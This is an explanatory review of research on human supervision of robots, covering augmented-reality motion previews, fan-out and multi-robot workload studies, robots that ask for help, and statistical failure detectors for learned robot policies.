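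Thirty-two people judged whether each of 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table. In one round, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. In another, the arm stayed still while a monitor showed its future positions among scanned images of the blocks, and people could choose the viewing angle. In a third, a Microsoft HoloLens headset showed the same positions above the real table, and people could walk around them.

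| Display | Correct judgements | Sensitivity, d′ | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, arm moving | 60% | 0.82 | Not comparable |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 seconds |
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 seconds |

The measure d′ corrects for people who tend to give the same answer. It is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who catches 80% of collisions and raises a false alarm on 20% of safe movements scores about 1.68. Someone who predicts a collision every time catches them all but scores zero.

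The headset was significantly better than the monitor on accuracy, d′ and time. The monitor was not significantly better than having no display. Participants were 7.4 seconds faster with the headset than with the monitor, a 38% reduction in time. Rosen and colleagues report 62% because they divided the difference by the headset's time instead of the monitor's.

The comparison with no display is less reliable. Everyone did the round without a display first, and all three rounds used the same 14 movements, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. The comparison between the monitor and the headset is fairer because half of the participants used the monitor first and half used the headset first.

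People with the headset still got about one movement in four wrong, even though it showed them the whole path the arm would take. They had to judge small gaps between the path and the blocks, and some blocks hid others. The HoloLens also had a narrow field of view, sometimes drew the path slightly out of line, and could not show the virtual arm passing behind a real block. A program given the blocks' positions could have marked the collisions, leaving people to look for objects the program had missed.

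Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea with a flying robot in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*. Several of their designs helped people work more efficiently near the robot than when they could only see which way it was facing. This is evidence that displaying intended motion is useful in practice. But efficiency does not measure how accurately people predicted the flight, and a small drone has no arm joints to keep track of.

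### Previews of a learned policy

IHMC's planner fixes a movement in advance, so the preview can show that movement. A vision-language-action model typically plans only a few movements before it takes in new observations. Suppose a policy generates 50 commands at a time and the robot carries out 50 a second. A preview of one batch would show one second of planned motion. If the policy generated a new batch after every command, everything in the preview after the first fiftieth of a second could change.

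The people with headsets took about 12 seconds to judge a movement, so a supervisor couldn't check either preview unless the robot waited. Larger batches would give the supervisor more time but make the robot slower to react.

An engineer can look further ahead by simulating the policy. A program gives the current camera image to the policy, which chooses a movement. A world model predicts the next image, the policy responds to that image, and the cycle repeats. The supervisor then sees a video of what the robot may do over the next ten seconds and what may happen to the shirt.

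Errors in a predicted video carry forward because each predicted image affects the next command. If the video shows the sleeve slightly to the left of where it would really be, the simulated policy will reach for the wrong place and the rest of the video will follow from that mistake. World models can also fail to predict sharp drops in success like those in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so a predicted video could show a clean grasp when the real robot would miss because the bottle was slightly turned.

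Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 1,000 attempts. The video shows a failure before 24 of them, but also before 48 of the 960 successes. A supervisor who stopped the robot after every video of a failure would catch 60% of the failures, but two-thirds of the stops would be unnecessary. Before the other 16 failures, the supervisor would have seen a video of the robot succeeding and might be slower to react than with no video at all. Researchers should therefore test how a video changes people's interventions, because even a realistic video can lead to bad interventions.

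### Seeing or feeling the machine's commands

A display can also show what a machine is currently trying to do. Operators know their own commands, but a supervisor usually sees only the resulting movement. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested whether giving the supervisor a copy of the commands would help.

In their simplest model, a controller moves a cursor towards a target. If r is the target's position, y the cursor's position and K the strength of the controller's response, the command is roughly

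u = K(r − y)

An observer who knows the command can rearrange this to estimate the target:

r ≈ y + u/K

For instance, if the cursor is at 10, K is 4 and the command is 8, the target is at about 12. Someone who sees only the cursor has to wait for it to reach the target. In a simulation that included a human-like delay, using the command reduced the estimate's average error from 0.66 to 0.46.

Ten people then watched a cursor follow one of three moving targets and pressed a key to say which. A hidden person, standing in for an automated system, controlled the cursor with a joystick. Participants were right 86.6% of the time with only the cursor to go by, 84.7% when they could also see a second joystick copying the first, and 88.3% when they rested a hand on the second joystick and felt it move. Only the difference between seeing and feeling the joystick move was statistically significant.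 Some participants said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting.

The hidden person also followed the target less closely in the rounds with a moving joystick, which may have masked some of the benefit. The experiment suggests that feeling a command is better than seeing it, but it doesn't suggest that either is better than watching the cursor alone.

This would be harder for a robot with many joints. The cursor had one command, whereas an arm with seven joints has at least seven, which a person would have to interpret together. The calculation also relies on a constant K, but a learned policy may respond strongly to an object in one place and weakly to the same object in another, so its command reveals its goal less directly.

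### Fewer things to command

Operators face a related problem when a robot has more joints than their controller has axes. They usually solve it by switching between modes. A joystick with two axes might move the hand sideways and forwards in one mode, and raise and turn it in the next. Commanding seven joints two at a time takes four modes, and commanding all 75 of NEO's joints this way would take 38.

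In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) report that people with disabilities who used a robot arm every day described switching modes as a major problem. Even able-bodied users spent about 17% of their time switching modes. The researchers then had the robot switch automatically when a simple model predicted that this would save time, and users were more satisfied. However, automatic switching also gives the user something new to predict, because the robot may change what a push on the joystick does.

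Another approach learns which joints should move together. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained a neural network on demonstrations of tasks. One part of the network compresses each seven-joint movement into a few numbers. Another part, the decoder, learns to rebuild the movement from those numbers and the robot's current state:

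a = φ(z, s)

Here s is the state, z is the short list of numbers, and a is the movement of all seven joints. After training, the joystick supplies z. The same push of the joystick can make the robot carry a spoon across the table at one point in the task and tip it at another.

Losey and colleagues set out three properties that make such a mapping usable. Some sequence of joystick movements must move the arm between any two states in the demonstrations. The same push must have a similar effect in similar states. A harder push must produce a larger movement.

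A simplified decoder shows why these properties matter:

a = B(s)z

B(s) is a table with seven rows, one for each joint, and two columns, one for each axis of the joystick. In any posture, the joystick can only combine the two patterns of movement in those columns, so most ways of moving the arm are unavailable. The arm can reach other postures only because the table changes as the arm moves. But if the table changes abruptly, the user can't anticipate what a push of the joystick will do. Suppose the wrist's entry in the first column is 0 above a bowl and 1 beside a cup. A user can get used to the wrist turning gradually more as the arm moves from the bowl to the cup, but if the entry jumped from 0 to 1 halfway, the wrist would turn suddenly and spill the soup.

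In tests with a real arm, people completed eating and cooking tasks more efficiently with the learned controls and found the tasks easier. These results are about operating the arm and don't show whether somebody watching could have predicted its movements.

### Simple commands and complicated behaviour

An operator who turns the wrist too far can push the joystick back, but a supervisor has to predict further ahead. If a learned policy chose z in place of the person, the decoder would still limit the arm to two patterns of movement at a time, which might make its posture easier to follow. But the policy could base z on thousands of pixels, and the supervisor would have to know how it responded to them to predict what the arm would do.

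In the 2015 final, simple commands could have complicated results. Operators often dragged a marker to where they wanted the robot's hand, and software found joint angles that would put it there. Atkeson and colleagues report that this kind of software was hard to tune to keep the arm from moving wildly. They also found that adding a seventh joint to the arm made planning much easier. But that joint also gives the elbow more possible positions, which may make the arm harder for a person to predict.

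Some teams let the operator start a whole scripted action, such as turning a valve or using a drill, with one click. Atkeson and colleagues suggest that the ideal interface might be little more than a large green button to go and a much larger red one to stop. The person would still have to know when to press stop. KAIST, the Korean team that won, had problems because the drill bit in the final was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A supervisor with only two buttons would have had to notice the longer bit and work out how it would affect the cut.

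## Supervising many robots and relying on calls for help

A preview lets a supervisor check one robot before it moves, but a person in Manila supervising 50 shop robots can't watch 50 previews. Although the robots' combined state has hundreds of variables, the supervisor mainly has to know which robot will need attention next.

A simpler way to describe a team is to give each robot a status, such as "waiting for a new goal" or "carrying an object along a known route". With 22 possible statuses, a team of eight robots still has 22⁸, or about 55 billion, combinations. Five statuses give 390,625 combinations, or 495 if only the number of robots in each status matters. Researchers have used both lists to model the same simulated task. The shorter list is manageable, but it leaves out differences that may show which robot is about to get into trouble.

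### Fan-out

Fan-out is the usual estimate of how many robots one person can manage. It uses two averages: neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then has to spend on it.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can attend to four others in the meantime and so manage five robots in total, a fan-out of 5. For one person to manage 50 robots that each need two minutes of help at a time, each robot would have to run unattended for 98 minutes between interactions.

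The formula leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. Suppose the person needs 5 seconds to decide which robot to help next. Each robot then takes up 20 seconds of the person's time in every 75-second cycle. Since 75/20 is 3.75, the person can keep up with only three robots.

It also leaves out the time one robot spends waiting when two need help at the same moment. A supervisor who has been busy elsewhere may have lost track of what a robot was doing, which makes the interaction longer. Because neglect time is an average, a supervisor who relies on it will return too late whenever a robot gets into trouble sooner than usual.

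### Models of one person with several robots

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced these averages with four sets of records, which cover how a robot's status changes while a person attends to it, how it changes afterwards, how long the person takes to switch robots, and which robot the person picks. A program repeatedly draws from these records to simulate a whole mission.

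The researchers tested the model on 64 people, who each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect objects from an unmapped building, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. People chose the robots' destinations and could change their routes. To pick up each object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for interpreting camera images.

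The 16 people who had no automated help scored best with four to six robots. When they had eight, they tended to send in more than they could use, then spent the last minute turning back robots that hadn't collected anything. Only three people left some of the eight robots unused. The others seem to have misjudged how much they could do a few minutes later, which is a different error from misjudging a robot.

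The model then predicted how two new features would affect the results. For software that suggested cities on the map, all its predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed averages. For robots that could choose their own goals, it predicted too few losses in teams of two. Crandall and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted these robots too much, but did not test this. The test of the model was lenient, because the intervals were fairly wide, with only 16 people in each group, and the researchers had rescaled the predictions to correct the model's known errors.

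Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) later used the model in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* to work out which robots a person should attend to first in each minute of the mission. Twelve new participants directed eight robots in three ways: choosing robots themselves, receiving recommendations, or letting the computer choose.

The model's forecast for the last of these was wrong, partly because of a computer upgrade. The new mouse wheel was more sensitive, which cut the average time for finding a city from 20 seconds to 15. After the researchers corrected for this, the model still predicted too many objects and less than half of the robot losses that occurred. People took about 1.6 seconds longer per interaction than in the first study, apparently because they sometimes had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. Once the researchers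 entered the observed interaction times, the forecast fitted the results.

Letting the computer choose reduced the workload people reported, but scores did not differ significantly between the three methods (p = 0.61), and eight of the 12 participants liked this method least. A supervisor who relies on calls for help also does not choose which robot to look at, so each call may take longer than an interaction the supervisor had planned.

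### One person with about 100 robots

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from a November 2021 exercise at a US Army urban training site, where one commander at a time directed a swarm of small drones and ground vehicles through a virtual-reality headset. The system handled real and simulated vehicles in the same way.

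The commander rarely had to deal with vehicles one by one and could instead order, for example, a survey of a building. Software could then pick nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The team had prepared the missions in advance and could refine them in simulation, so the commander often only had to start the next phase. A synthetic voice announced when a task had failed.

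The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from wearable sensors and a noise meter. The system classified 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the commanders crossed the overload threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time.

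This is good evidence that a well-trained person can direct a very large team, but there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The program that estimated their workload was trained on a different task, and it took the visual part of the workload from a model instead of measuring it. Workload also doesn't measure how accurately the commanders predicted what the vehicles would do.

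The result may not apply to other robots either. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, adding ground robots increased people's workload and often reduced overall performance. She noted that ground robots face kerbs and other barriers that drones often avoid. Humanoids working among people would face many more obstacles than drones flying above the rooftops.

### Seeing what a swarm is doing

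A commander who directs robots as groups has to recognise what each group is doing. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested this by showing people simulated swarms against a background of visual noise. The swarms gathered at a point, flocked together or spread out. People were good at recognising all three behaviours, and gathering was the easiest.

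This helps a supervisor predict roughly where a swarm is going, but the overall pattern can hide a robot that needs help. If one of 100 drones drifts 50 metres off course, the swarm's average position moves by only half a metre. A supervisor watching the group could predict its path correctly and still miss a drone heading for a power line.

### Keeping track of what the supervisor believes

In *Use of Simulated Mental Models and Real-time Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Swaminathan, Ren and colleagues propose that the swarm's software simulate what the supervisor believes about each robot. The software compares this simulated belief with the robots' actual plans and sends a message when the two differ too much. This could spare the supervisor constant updates while still reporting the changes that matter.

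The demonstration tracks one belief, which is how long a mission will take. If T is the time the supervisor is assumed to expect, δ is the difference between the robots' current estimate and T, and θ is a threshold, the rule in its simplest form is

T becomes T + δ if |δ| > θ

Suppose the supervisor expects a mission to take 10 minutes and the threshold is one minute. A blocked aisle raises the robots' estimate to 11.5 minutes, so the software sends a message and records 11.5 minutes as the supervisor's new expectation, even if the supervisor missed the message or didn't believe it.

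Mission time is also a poor substitute for a full mental model. If a robot took a different route of the same length, the supervisor would receive no message and might look for it in the wrong place. The planner can relax its instructions when it can't satisfy all of them, and a plan that violated one but finished on time would not trigger a message either.

In the 2018 supervisor experiment, the robots changed their movements to suit the supervisor's estimated beliefs. In Swaminathan and colleagues' method, the simulated beliefs affect only the messages, and a separate planner chooses the routes. They show the method working in two simulated missions and plan a user study to test whether it improves people's awareness.

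### Robots that ask for help

Supervisors would have much less to predict if each robot called them when it needed help. A supervisor of 50 robots could attend to the one that called and ignore the other 49, and a humanoid's 75 joints would make no difference to how the supervisor divided their attention. This is probably the best reply to the worry that people can't predict complex robots, but it only works if the calls are reliable, early enough and not too frequent.

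In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues developed a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the table. The language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot must then decide whether the best option is good enough to act on.

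The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the cut-off from past cases. An engineer collects, say, 99 situations in which the right answer is known and scores each one as

score = 1 − probability given to the right answer

For a target of 90%, the engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the plastic bowl gets 0.8 and nothing else reaches 0.3, the robot goes ahead.

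The right option will be among those remaining at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new situations resemble the 99 past ones. This guarantee is an average over all situations, so if 5% of instructions involve glassware and the right option is missing every time, the robot can still meet the target by including it in 95% of the other cases. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step, not whether the hand will drop the bowl.

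### Learning when a call is useful

A robot may also need help when it has made no obvious choice, such as when it has stopped making progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that decides when an exploring robot should call a person. It was trained on 134 simulated missions based on the tunnel experiment in which Jiang and colleagues compared novices with experts. The policy learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add, so it could avoid calling when the robot was stuck but a person was unlikely to help.

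Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check pictures of objects the robot had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts, and one with alerts based on fixed rules. The rules raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

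| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Successful alerts | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

An alert counted as successful if the person intervened and the robot then explored more ground. The learned alerts were significantly better than the fixed rules on every measure in the table, although the difference in success rate was only narrowly significant (p = 0.048). Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the pictures.

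These results show that calls can help people supervise a real robot. The person may not have caused the progress that followed an alert, but in a simulated comparison of 40 situations, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help than without. The study doesn't report how often the robot needed help but didn't call.

Even with the learned alerts, one robot called about every 56 seconds. Recovery took an average of 11 seconds after an alert. If every call took that long, about five such robots would take up all of one person's time. Spot was exploring difficult ground, and a robot on a routine task should call less often.

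### Failure detectors for learned policies

For a robot such as Isaac 0, a failure may begin with a slightly poor grasp while the arm keeps moving normally. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models. The detector is a small second network, trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts, that converts the model's internal activations into a score as the robot works. An alarm sounds if the score gets too high, so the supervisor doesn't have to interpret the activations.

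The detector also uses conformal prediction. In a simplified version with one fixed threshold, an engineer records the highest score reached in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

This procedure controls the false-alarm rate but not the share of failures the detector catches. An engineer can measure that share only by observing failures. If a robot fails in 2% of runs, it takes about 1,000 runs to see 20 failures. If the detector caught 18 of them, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

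### How many calls are real

Suppose that the true detection rate is 90%, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the robot fails in 2% of runs. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Runs | Monitor calls | Monitor is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot would fail | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Robot would succeed | 980 | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the monitor's 67 calls for help, or 27%, are real. The monitor misses two failures, which is 0.2% of all runs. Without the monitor, the supervisor would have to find 20 failures in 1,000 runs, so using it removes most of the work of prediction. But the supervisor still has to judge whether each call is real.

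Making the robot more reliable lowers the share of calls that are real, unless the monitor also improves. If the robot failed in only 0.5% of runs and the monitor stayed the same, about 8% of calls would be real. A supervisor who had learned to dismiss calls would usually be right, but might then dismiss the few that mattered. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1%, with the original failure rate, would make about 65% of calls real.

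The number of calls also limits how many robots one person can supervise. If each robot calls once every 30 minutes and each call takes two minutes, 15 robots take up all of the supervisor's time. In practice the limit is lower, because calls arrive irregularly. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with ten robots and about four minutes with 12. These figures are somewhat too high, since a robot that is already waiting can't call again.

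Over an eight-hour shift, ten robots would make 160 calls. If 27% were real, the supervisor would deal with about 43 real problems and 117 false alarms, and the monitor would miss about five failures. The supervisor can take two minutes to deal with a spoiled shirt, but the robot needs an automatic response to immediate dangers, such as a hand in its path.

### When the monitor is wrong

A supervisor with a good monitor does not have to predict every movement of every robot, but still has to understand when the monitor is likely to be wrong. The monitor is least reliable in conditions unlike those in which engineers calibrated it, such as after a policy update, after a camera is moved, or when the robot handles a new kind of garment. These changes can also make the policy fail more often, so the robot's calls for help may be least reliable when it needs help most.

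The monitor can also share the policy's blind spots, for instance when the robot's hand hides a missed grasp from the camera. A separate camera would help detect the missed grasp, but not a fold that looks correct and is wrong underneath. If every robot in a fleet runs the same policy and monitor, one unfamiliar type of package could cause many failures on the same day without any robot calling for help.

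A failing monitor may be hard to notice from the calls alone. Suppose an update to the policy reduces the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 50% and everything else stays the same. In 1,000 runs, missed failures rise from 2 to 10, but calls fall only from 67 to 59. A supervisor could easily take the drop in calls as a sign that the robots had improved.

Somebody therefore has to check runs in which the monitor didn't call for help. A random sample of 300 such runs would contain, on average, about three failures after the update, compared with fewer than one before. A sample that small could still miss the change by chance, and most checks would find nothing wrong. But the checks give the supervisor evidence about the monitor that its calls can't provide, and they are most useful straight after a change to the robot, its policy or its surroundings.
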